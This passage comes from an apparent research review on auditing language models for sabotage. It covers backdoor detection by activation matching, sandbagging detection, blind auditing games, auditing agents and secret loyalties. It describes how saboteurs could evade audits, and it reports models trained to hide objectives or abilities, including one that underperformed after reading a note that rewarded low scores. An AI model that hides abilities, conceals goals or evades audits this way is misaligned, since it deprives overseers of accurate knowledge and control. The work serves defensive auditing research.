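The trained anchor should learn to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not a hidden behavior that the ordinary prompts never activate. The auditor then runs both models on a second set of prompts and scores each one by how much they disagree:

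s(x) = Σ_l (1 − cos(h_l^ref(x), h_l^sus(x))).

Here cos is the cosine similarity. Prompts that resemble the trigger also tend to score high, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly. For the backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter, the highest-scoring prompts included ordinary questions about Harry Potter and expressions of obsession with other fictional series. Neither kind of prompt activated the backdoor.

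The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect and ranked the groups by average score. Claude Opus 4.7 rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behavior. They measured the quality of each ranking with nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which divides each group's relevance by the base-2 logarithm of its rank plus one, adds up the results, and divides that sum by the sum for the best possible order. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group ranks first and 0.2 when it ranks 31st.

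| Hidden behavior | Models | nDCG | Average for random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors the team trained | 4 | 0.62 to 0.78 | 0.18 to 0.31 |
| Backdoors from other researchers | 4 | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| Sandbagging on multiple-choice questions | 1 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheating on graded coding tasks | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 1 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

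The method was clearly better than chance on all eight backdoors. One of them made the model favor redistribution only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. The top-ranked groups included claims to be a civil rights lawyer and discussions of education policy, so the ranking exposed each half of the trigger separately. Two other backdoors were in models from the ETH Zurich contest. Their triggers were arbitrary strings that no other prompt would resemble, so the ranking could not recover them. However, requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks ranked near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

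The censorship results are weaker. DeepSeek's score is only about one standard deviation above the random average, and none of its top ten groups was relevant. For Qwen2.5, a version of the score based on distance instead of angle reached 0.54, and politically sensitive questions about China ranked first. Those questions did not stand out in the same comparison between Llama 2's pretrained and chat versions. This indicates that Qwen's post-training changed how it handles these topics, but the researchers say it does not show that anyone intended the change.

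The prompt set probably makes detection look easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They thought any large collection would contain such groups, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote most of the set without being told about any backdoor. The method also always ranks some group first, even for an honest model. The researchers showed that one suspect's ranking rarely matched another suspect's hidden behavior, so the scores depend on the particular model, but they did not show how an auditor would recognize an honest fine-tune. For example, the method got a perfect score on the cheating model, but nearly all of that model's extra training involved graded tasks, so honest training on them might have produced the same ranking.

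The scores can also help with other methods. Only one of the 512 texts that the Harry Potter model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and activation matching ranked it second.

### Without a trusted parent

If the saboteur may also have altered the parent, the auditor can compare the checkpoint with a model from an unrelated developer. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on two of their Qwen2.5 backdoors, using a Llama 3.1 model for comparison and a learned conversion between the two models' activations. The scores fell from 0.73 and 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.40, still above the random average of 0.28. For one of the backdoors, no relevant group remained in the top ten.

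Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare unrelated models with a crosscoder that reserves some features for each model before training, so they can't become shared. In a simulation with known differences, this version found more of them than a standard crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. When applied to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, it found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with these features changed the models' answers in the expected direction. Both features reflect broad biases that show up whenever someone raises the subject. A rare backdoor would be harder to find among the many innocent differences between two developers' models.

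### A saboteur who expects activation matching

Haselhorst's team also used the Harry Potter backdoor to test an adaptive saboteur, who adds a training penalty that keeps the suspect's activations close to the anchor's on selected prompts. The team applied the penalty either to near-misses alone (prompts that resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor) or to both near-misses and ordinary prompts.

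| Prompts with the penalty | Penalty strength | Backdoor works | Rank of Harry Potter group (of 518) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Near-misses | 10 | 43% | 9 |
| Near-misses | 25 | 44% | 14 |
| Near-misses | 50 | 35% | 16 |
| Near-misses and ordinary | 10 | 48% | 31 |
| Near-misses and ordinary | 25 | 31% | 22 |
| Near-misses and ordinary | 50 | 13% | 86 |

The researchers conclude that the saboteur cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. The penalty made the backdoor much less reliable, and in the penalized versions it also activated on 2% to 13% of prompts that should not have triggered it, which might alert users. But a saboteur may be satisfied with an unreliable backdoor, and in the version whose backdoor worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group ranked only 31st. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have seen it in one of the six penalized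 models.

The team describes this analysis as preliminary. It covers one trigger in one model, with a single training run for each setting. It does not establish whether a different training procedure could make the penalized backdoor reliable again. The saboteur used the public anchor as a stand-in for the auditor's trained reference, and a saboteur who could rehearse the whole audit might do better.

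Another assumption of the test was that the saboteur did not know which ordinary prompts the auditor would use for matching. This is reasonable for an outside supplier, but an employee of the company running the audit might be able to look up the prompts. A developer that adopts this method should therefore keep them from anyone who trains the models it audits.

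## Finding a deliberately weakened model

A backdoor adds a behavior that an auditor can at least hope to find. A weakened model may contain no trigger and no malicious response, and its only defect may be that honest training would have made it better. A saboteur can weaken a model in several ways:

- remove an ability, so that the finished weights don't contain it
- hide an ability, so that the model keeps it but does badly on tests (sandbagging)
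- reduce a safety property, such as how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests

The saboteur might remove an ability by mislabeling training examples or choosing settings that make the model learn poorly. The model's low test scores then accurately reflect its ability, just as they would after a run that went badly without sabotage.

A hidden ability leaves an auditor more to find, because the weights still contain the ability and a learned rule about when to use it. An auditor who disrupts the rule can recover the ability. A saboteur might hide an ability so that a dangerous model passes its safety tests and the developer releases it with weaker safeguards.

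Failing to find a hidden ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it, because a prompt the auditor hasn't tried might still work. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the ability, such as one that includes a French–English dictionary in a translation test, doesn't count.

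### How many questions a small loss takes

Suppose that honest training would have produced a model with 70% accuracy and the saboteur's version has 68%. Each model's score on a test depends partly on which questions the test happens to include. If p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies, the number of independent questions each model must answer is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

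The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 70% and 68%, n is about 8,400. Because the gap is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of questions needed.

| Honest accuracy | Weakened accuracy | Questions per model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 90 |
| 70% | 60% | 350 |
| 70% | 65% | 1,400 |
| 70% | 68% | 8,400 |
| 70% | 69% | 33,000 |

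MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has more than 15,000 questions, enough to detect a two-point gap. Tests of more complex work are much smaller. On a 78-task test, an auditor comparing two models that each solve about half the tasks could reliably detect only gaps of about 22 points or more.

Giving both models the same questions helps, because only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong reveal a difference. If 10% of questions are like this, about 2,000 questions in total are enough to detect the two-point gap.

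Adding questions measures each checkpoint more precisely, but it doesn't show what caused the gap. Two honest runs on the same data can produce models of different quality because they start from different random weights or see the examples in a different order. If accuracy across honest runs were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, about 16% of pairs of honest models would differ by at least 2 points, no matter how many questions the test has.

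Suppose honest runs average 70% and sabotaged runs average 68%, with scores in both groups normally distributed and a standard deviation of 1 point. A score of 68% is then about 7.4 times as likely after sabotage, but at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises the probability of sabotage to only about 0.7%. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the score is only 1.6 times as likely after sabotage and is very weak evidence. An auditor would need several honest runs to estimate the real spread, and a developer can seldom afford to repeat a large training run for this purpose.

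### Password-locked models

Researchers study hidden abilities with password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt and colleagues made theirs by fine-tuning a model on a strong model's answers to prompts with the password and a much weaker model's answers to prompts without it. The password acts like a backdoor trigger that turns good performance on. Researchers can use it to confirm that the ability is still there, then measure how much of the ability an auditor can recover without it.

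The most effective recovery method was fine-tuning on correct solutions. The team hid coding, math, code-criticism and multiple-choice abilities in models with about 7 billion weights. On tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering performance on multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password.

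The method needs good solutions to train on. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, made the locked models better than Llama 7B but often left them well below their hidden level. This is a problem for auditors who suspect a model of hiding an ability that exceeds their own.

If the auditors can recognize a correct answer but can't write one, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for success. This method recovered most of the coding and code-criticism ability. It worked much less well on math, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

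Abilities hidden from the start of training may be harder to recover. In a toy experiment on models with 18 million weights, abilities locked from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock as abilities locked by later fine-tuning, though the amount was still small. Greenblatt and colleagues did not test models trained to resist fine-tuning. Felix Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) later built password-locked models that resisted steering, but fine-tuning still recovered their abilities.

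### Noise injection

An auditor without correct solutions can try damaging the model slightly. Random changes to the weights should make an honest model worse, but they may disrupt a sandbagging model's rule for underperforming before they destroy the underlying skill. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random numbers from a normal distribution to the weights and raised the standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in 100 steps. They repeated this with five sets of random numbers and calculated the improvement ratio

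φ = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise.

The table gives a selection of their results.

| Model | Test | Reason for underperforming | φ when honest | φ when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Hazardous knowledge | Instructions in the prompt | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Phi-3-medium | School science | Instructions in the prompt | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B | Hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
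| DeepSeek Math 7B | School math | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large | School math | A note that rewarded low scores | 1.08 | 1.52 |

Mistral Large was not instructed to fail, but it found a developer's note stating that a model that did too well at math would not be deployed. Its accuracy on 30 problems was 67%. Two versions of the model with added noise answered all 30 correctly, and their written reasoning did not mention the note. A simple classifier that used only φ was 96% accurate on models it was not trained on.

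These results are weaker evidence about insider sabotage than they appear. Most of the models were told to fail in their prompts, and an auditor could delete those instructions. Only two were password-locked. The ratio also uses the best of about 500 noisy versions, so it can exceed 1 for an honest model by chance alone. An honest Llama-3-8B reached 1.14 on the math test.

More selective damage may work better. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, studied attention heads, the units in each layer that carry out attention. They recorded the heads' outputs on 400 MMLU questions, once with a prompt to answer correctly and once with a prompt to fail. They grouped heads whose outputs varied together, then identified the heads whose links to their own group weakened most when the model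 failed on purpose.

The researchers chose attention heads by comparing each model's honest and sandbagging states. Switching those heads off just before the answer recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off random heads, in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping. It lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. But an auditor who doesn't know a model's password can't put it into the honest state to make that comparison.

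### The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested many of these methods in a contest run by FAR.AI, a research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. A red team prepared five models, some honest and some sandbagging, and chose the tests. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. The red team trained the underperformance directly into the weights, as an insider could.

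A practice round taught the red team to avoid implausible errors. The red team had trained one model on deliberately bad code, and the blue team spotted errors such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. The blue team put the probability of sandbagging at 91% for this model, but only 49% for another sandbagging model trained on weaker models' genuine mistakes.

For the final round, the red team made both sandbagging models imitate Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although they were fine-tunes of the much stronger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. It also gave some models harmless but odd habits to cause false alarms. The blue team had the weights and could change any input. It could compare each suspect with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which it knew was not sandbagging, but the rules barred it from identifying the suspects' base models. It had 160 person-hours to investigate the suspects without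 training them, then 80 more in which it could fine-tune them on up to 16 correct solutions.

The blue team's estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging were as follows.

| Model | What it was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges only; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
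| Baobab | Honest; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest; switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

To win, the blue team had to assign every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every honest model at most 50%, which probably made its estimates more extreme. At first it classified only Oak correctly and recommended deploying only Cedar. After training, it classified Cedar and Maple correctly but got Oak wrong.

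Reading the models' answers did not expose Cedar, because its mistakes looked like those of a real weaker model. It scored 75% on a set of reasoning problems and 31% on the hacking challenges without the password, compared with 90% and 58% with it. Cruder sandbagging can leave a pattern. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, when told to do badly, tended to choose answers by their position in the list. But a more capable model could imitate a normal spread of answers.

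Reading transcripts also made honest models look suspicious. An AI agent that compared transcripts flagged Baobab's score of 49.9% on one test as suspicious because it was so close to half. Yew was the blue team's own trusted model with padding, but the team expected more from it because of its size, so ordinary weakness, such as repeating commands that had already failed, looked like sandbagging.

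Changing the prompt was no more reliable. The blue team tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including some with Bible verses. Honest models often improved as much as sandbagging ones, and Cedar improved less than Yew.

The best method before training was a deception probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. The blue team trained probes to distinguish a model's activations when it was told to play an honest character from its activations when it was told to play a dishonest one. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, and later analysis found that they were lower when Cedar had its password. But Baobab's double negatives also set off the probes, and the probes didn't work properly on Oak, so the blue team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict on Cedar.

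Fine-tuning on a single correct solution worked best overall. It raised Cedar's performance above the level reached with the password. The blue team ran out of time to try it on the hacking challenges, but in a later experiment it raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points. Oak's password raised that score by only 13 points, so the improvement after training can greatly overstate a model's hidden ability.

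Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted Llama model gained 10 on some of the reasoning problems. If the blue team had treated a 10-point gain as proof of sabotage, it would have wrongly accused both.

Training Cedar on one science solution raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points. Oak, which underperformed on only one kind of task, didn't improve on one test after training on another. An auditor therefore can't assume that unlocking one ability will unlock the rest, despite the earlier results on password-locked models.

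After the game, the researchers tried noise injection on Cedar and Oak. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.04 on tasks where they did not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model. The 1.09 average was also far below the ratios that Tice and colleagues found for their two password-locked models.

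*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* used activation-matched fine-tuning to expose a sandbagging model. But that model scored near chance without its trigger, which is a much cruder disguise than Cedar's.

The game had only ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate detection rates. The rules also barred the red team from training its models against probes or other methods that use a model's internals, so a saboteur who did this could be harder to catch.

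### Whether benchmarks are enough

Banerjee and Aarne's view that benchmarks readily expose degraded abilities is reasonable when the loss is large and someone measures the affected task. An auditor who could compare Cedar with its parent model would have seen a 14-point drop on the reasoning problems and could have rejected the checkpoint without finding the password.

However, harmless changes can also cause large drops. When the red team taught Baobab and Maple their odd habits, each lost 11 points on the hacking challenges, although with only 78 challenges some of the drop may be chance. Yew scored 68% at tic-tac-toe, compared with 97% for the model it copied, probably because the extra layers slowed it down and many games timed out. The researchers left these results out of the contest.

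Taylor and colleagues also required honest models to score within 5 points of their originals on the tests that counted. They explain that nobody has a reliable way to show that a model has lost an ability and isn't hiding it. The game therefore did not test whether auditors can recognize a model whose abilities a saboteur has removed.

The developer of a new model doesn't know what it would score if no one had weakened it. They can estimate that score from smaller models or earlier runs, but a small drop from sabotage may fall within the estimate's margin of error.

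A saboteur who knows the benchmarks could keep them from detecting the weakness. Oak did badly when its tool descriptions used the usual four-space indentation and better when they used two spaces. The same kind of training could presumably work in reverse, producing a model that shows no loss in the benchmark's format but does badly in the customer's. Monitoring real work might reveal the weakness, if the developer can judge the quality of that work.

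A hidden ability may have an innocent cause. Developers sometimes try to train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, and a shallow version of this training hides the knowledge without removing it. Quick recovery after fine-tuning therefore suggests that the ability was still present, but not that anyone meant to deceive the auditor.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune a model on correct solutions before measuring its dangerous abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. The training makes the measurement more accurate, and developers don't have to decide why the model underperformed. It does not identify a saboteur, and it can miss abilities for which the developer has no good solutions to train on.

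### Weakened safeguards

A model can keep its scores on math and coding while becoming less safe, so an auditor has to test each safety property separately. Small changes are also hard to measure. If an unsabotaged model complies with 1% of dangerous requests and a weakened one with 2%, an auditor needs about 2,300 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That difference could still matter a great deal if the model is widely used.

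A measured decline still wouldn't show intent. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning a chat model on ordinary data can weaken its refusals even when the person training it doesn't intend to. An insider who weakened a model deliberately could therefore claim it was a known side effect of fine-tuning.

The saboteur can also target a separate model that screens conversations for dangerous content. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that a small number of poisoned examples can plant a backdoor in such a classifier, and that this number stays roughly constant as the training set grows.

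## Blind audits of models with hidden behaviors

The sandbagging game that Taylor and colleagues organized was a blind audit. In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a hidden behavior, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it with limited access and time. The organizers know the answer, so they can grade the auditors' conclusions.

Auditors in a blind audit have a broader task than entrants in a trojan detection competition. They rarely have labeled examples, often have to identify the hidden behavior, and have to choose their methods and which oddities to pursue. A blind audit can therefore reveal bad judgment as well as weak tools, for instance when auditors have the right evidence but misread it.

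The organizers also have to decide whether to include models without hidden behaviors. If every model has a hidden behavior, the audit measures how often auditors find it, but not how often they would falsely accuse a colleague of sabotage.

### The hidden-objectives game

For a widely cited blind audit in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models even when people would dislike the results. Reward models grade a chatbot's answers during training. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught the model about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in any recipe. They then trained it to conceal its objective when asked about it.

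*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) describes an open copy of this model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues first trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on invented documents that described the biases. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited most of the biases, and finally to resist questions about its motives. The finished model also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

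In Anthropic's auditing game, four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and samples of the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed. Every team examined the same misaligned model, so the game did not measure the rate of false alarms.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, attributes the successes largely to access to the training data. But the team without the data also lacked the weights, so the game doesn't show how a team with only the weights would have done.

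Some of the other methods also depended on the data. Anthropic's researchers trained sparse autoencoders on data that included the invented documents, then used them to find features that were active when the model's reasoning involved its objective. An auditor who never received the documents would have to use a more general autoencoder. Sheshadri and colleagues tried one made for the original Llama model and found a feature that was active when their copy exploited a bias. But the feature also responded to chemistry and technology, and they are unsure whether it would have led a team to the objective.

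Another method exploited a gap in the concealment training, which covered only the model's replies as an assistant. The model revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples when researchers made it write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a text describing the assistant in the third person. Neither variant worked on the open copy after its concealment training, so an auditor can't assume a saboteur will leave this gap.

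A trusted parent model might partly make up for missing training data. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's predictions with its parent's on ordinary text and lists the tokens that stand out. On the open copy, the list included words related to at least a third of the 52 biases, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. The researchers could match words to biases because they already knew the biases, but an auditor would have to work out why a model had become more inclined to mention chocolate.

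Human teams can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, but AI agents can start fresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the same challenge to agents that could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. An agent working alone found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Five independent attempts at 13% would include a correct answer about half the time, but someone would still have to recognize it among the wrong ones.

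The agents' most useful tools were interpretability and a search of the training data by meaning, so their success again depended heavily on having the data. The researchers had also used this game while developing the agents, so the success rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model. In 2026, researchers reported in Transformer Circuits Thread that agents were better at finding the objective when they also had plain-language descriptions of the model's activations.

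### AuditBench

Finding out which hidden behaviors are hard to detect requires testing more than one model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain situations. One model subtly favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally.

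The team trained each behavior in four ways, combining two choices. The first choice was how to teach the behavior:

- **Demonstrations:** 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones
- **Documents:** 40,000 invented texts reporting that evaluators had observed the behavior in the model

The second was how to stop the model from confessing, or describing its hidden behavior when questioned. One method trained the model only on good, unrevealing answers. The other, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), also penalized examples of confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, models confessed on about 9% of test prompts if they had learned the behavior from demonstrations and 51% if they had learned it from documents. After KTO, the rates were about 1% and 2%.

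The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It did not have the training data, or the parent model to compare against. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

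Three of the tools get the model to write something other than a normal reply. In text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues from there. The agent could use each tool directly or through an assisted version, in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results.

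| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, used by hand | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The assisted tools helped because the agent made poor use of the manual ones. The agent never tried manual text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

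Other tools did harm by distracting the agent. Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, holds many test conversations with a model and scores them for signs of trouble. Its standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and agents that read its summaries spent time looking for problems such as self-preservation. They questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without the summaries. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

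Tools that read a model's internals gave mixed results. On models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders helped the agent find one behavior, a bias against AI regulation. In one version of that model, they raised the number of runs in which the agent found the bias from 1 of 16 to 8 of 16, because their features pointed to AI governance. On another model, which wrote code that only appeared to solve impossible problems, the features pointed to programming contests, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the behavior.

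Assisted user sampling worked on a behavior with something like a trigger. The model that favored Anthropic's researchers had learned from conversations with them, so the user messages it wrote often included a claim to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this lead and found the favoritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. None of the tools that read the model's internals helped with this behavior.

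The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the team had trained the behavior. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs when the model had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. It succeeded on only 22.2% when the model had been trained on demonstrations and KTO. On those models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A saboteur can choose the training method, so the lower success rate is the better guide for an auditor.

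Even that figure is inflated, because the agent had ten guesses and knew that each model had a hidden behavior. AuditBench has no honest models, and an agent that always makes ten guesses would falsely accuse an honest model ten times. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the team ran the tests, and a stronger agent might use the same tools better.

### An auditor for fine-tuning jobs

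Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) included honest models in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. They built an auditor for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4, has access to the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned one. After investigating, it returns a risk score from 0 to 10.

The team tested it on eight attacks that ordinary content filters miss. In one, the dataset teaches the model a cipher, and the model answers harmful requests only when they are in that cipher. In another, 1% of an otherwise harmless dataset is malicious. Others include a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a dataset of number sequences that a misaligned model had written. The five benign fine-tunes included one on Kashmiri, a language with little available text, and one on insecure code written for teaching.

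The agent audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools. With all the tools, it flagged malicious models in 56.2% of audits (90 of 160) and benign ones in 1% (1 of 100). It detected every attack at least once. To detect the cipher attack, it read a few training examples, worked out the cipher, sent the model a harmful question in that cipher, and decoded the answer.

| What the agent could use | Detection at a 1% false positive rate |
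|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The dataset | 23.1% |
| The dataset and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| The above, plus harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% |
| The above, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

These rates depend heavily on a few benign audits. If the auditor is allowed no false alarms, detection with the full set of tools falls from 56.2% to 6.2%, while detection without summaries and code is still 45.3%. The 100 benign audits covered only five models, so they are weak evidence of how the agent would treat a sixth. If the rates held and 1 fine-tune in 1,000 were malicious, about 5% of flags would be correct.

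Some benign models received high scores because of real flaws. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. A skilled auditor can also get a benign model to misbehave, which makes it harder to tell an attack from an ordinary weakness.

Combining several audits improved detection. A single agent that could only inspect the dataset and question both models caught 5.6% of attacks without any false alarms. When another agent reviewed ten such audits and investigated further, it caught 49.4%.

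### When the dataset is false

Egler and colleagues designed the auditor for a company that runs the training itself and so knows which dataset the model learned from. If a contractor or employee runs the training and hands over the dataset afterward, the auditor has only that person's word that the model was trained on it.

A false dataset would remove the clues that make the agent effective. Without examples of the cipher, the agent can't write a question in it, and if no example contains the trigger, it has no reason to try that phrase. The saboteur may not have to change much. In the attack with 1% malicious data, deleting that 1% would leave a file that looked nearly complete.

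The tests without the dataset suggest how poorly an auditor would detect hidden behaviors if it were withheld. The agent's detection rate was 1.4% when it could only question the models and 19.4% when it could only run the standard harmful requests. Nobody tested the agent with a false dataset, which might be worse than none because the agent could spend its time on harmless examples and then cite them as evidence that the model is safe.

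A saboteur might also add text to the dataset to mislead the auditor, such as a statement that the data are harmless. The team tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Narrow secret loyalties

A secret loyalty may be harder to find because it has no fixed trigger phrase. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained one into Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a user expressed extreme views and wanted to act on them to help a particular politician, the models encouraged harmful action. The researchers call the loyalty narrow because they chose this behavior in advance instead of leaving it to the model.

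The training data included conversations in which the model should refuse because the user was not extreme or supported another politician. This made the loyalty quite precise. In new conversations, it appeared about 70% of the time when it should have, at most 2.5% of the time when the user was not extreme, and at most 1% when the user supported another politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of knowledge, using only queries. They tried five techniques: asking directly, prefilling the answer, prefilling a supposedly private scratchpad, prompting without the chat format, and letting the model write the user's messages. Each technique produced 30 responses per model at each level, so the five techniques and three models together produced 450 responses per level.

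| Level | What the auditor knew | Responses that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
| 3 | When this loyalty appears, but not whom it favors | 0 of 450 |
| 4 | Whom it favors, but not when it appears | 21 of 450 (5%) |

At level 5, the auditor was given both. With this information, Petri elicited the loyal behavior in 40% of its 20 conversations with the smallest model, 50% with the middle one and 40% with the largest. But the original 1.5-billion-weight model, which had not been trained to be loyal, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations because it complied more readily with extreme requests. At levels 1 to 4, Petri's scores for the loyal 7-billion and 32-billion models were mostly indistinguishable from those for the originals.

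An auditor can look for a loyalty by comparing how a model treats different people. At level 5, Lamerton and Roger repeated the Petri audit of the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians' names, and the politician the model was loyal to stood out on three of four measures. At level 4 there was no clear difference. The level 4 result makes it less likely that auditors can find a secret loyalty by working through a finite list of people and organizations, because they may also have to guess the conditions under which it appears. With 100 candidates and 100 possible conditions, testing each combination 20 times would take 200,000 conversations.

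The detection rates may also have been low because the loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in those resembling the training data. The auditor may sometimes have created the right conditions without getting the behavior. Lamerton and Roger think a saboteur with better data could make the loyalty more reliable. That would make it more useful to the saboteur but perhaps also easier to elicit in an audit. Lamerton and Roger did not try methods that use the model's weights or activations.

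Inspecting the training data worked better. The researchers trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on mostly ordinary conversations mixed with some poisoned ones. For each dataset, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from 1 (fine as training data) to 5 (very concerning).

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
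| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Someone who read the top-rated conversations would have found a poisoned one in every dataset. It is hard to find an innocent explanation for a chatbot encouraging political violence, so one such conversation could be enough to start an investigation.

Real poisoning can be much rarer. With the same training setup, a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase needed fewer than 900 examples to work every time. Haiku gave the top rating to about 40% of the poisoned conversations and 2% of the ordinary ones. At those rates, if a million conversations included 900 poisoned ones, it would flag about 360 poisoned conversations and 20,000 ordinary ones, so a reviewer would read about 57 flagged conversations to find each poisoned one. This is tedious but feasible if the saboteur hands over the real data and the poisoned examples look harmful. An insider may be able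 to avoid both conditions.

The narrow loyalty needed far more training data than the fixed-trigger backdoor. The main models trained on about 60,000 conversations, and the loyalty still appeared only 70% of the time. If loyalties generally need this much data, a saboteur has more data to hide from anyone who examines the real dataset.

### Openly sabotaging models

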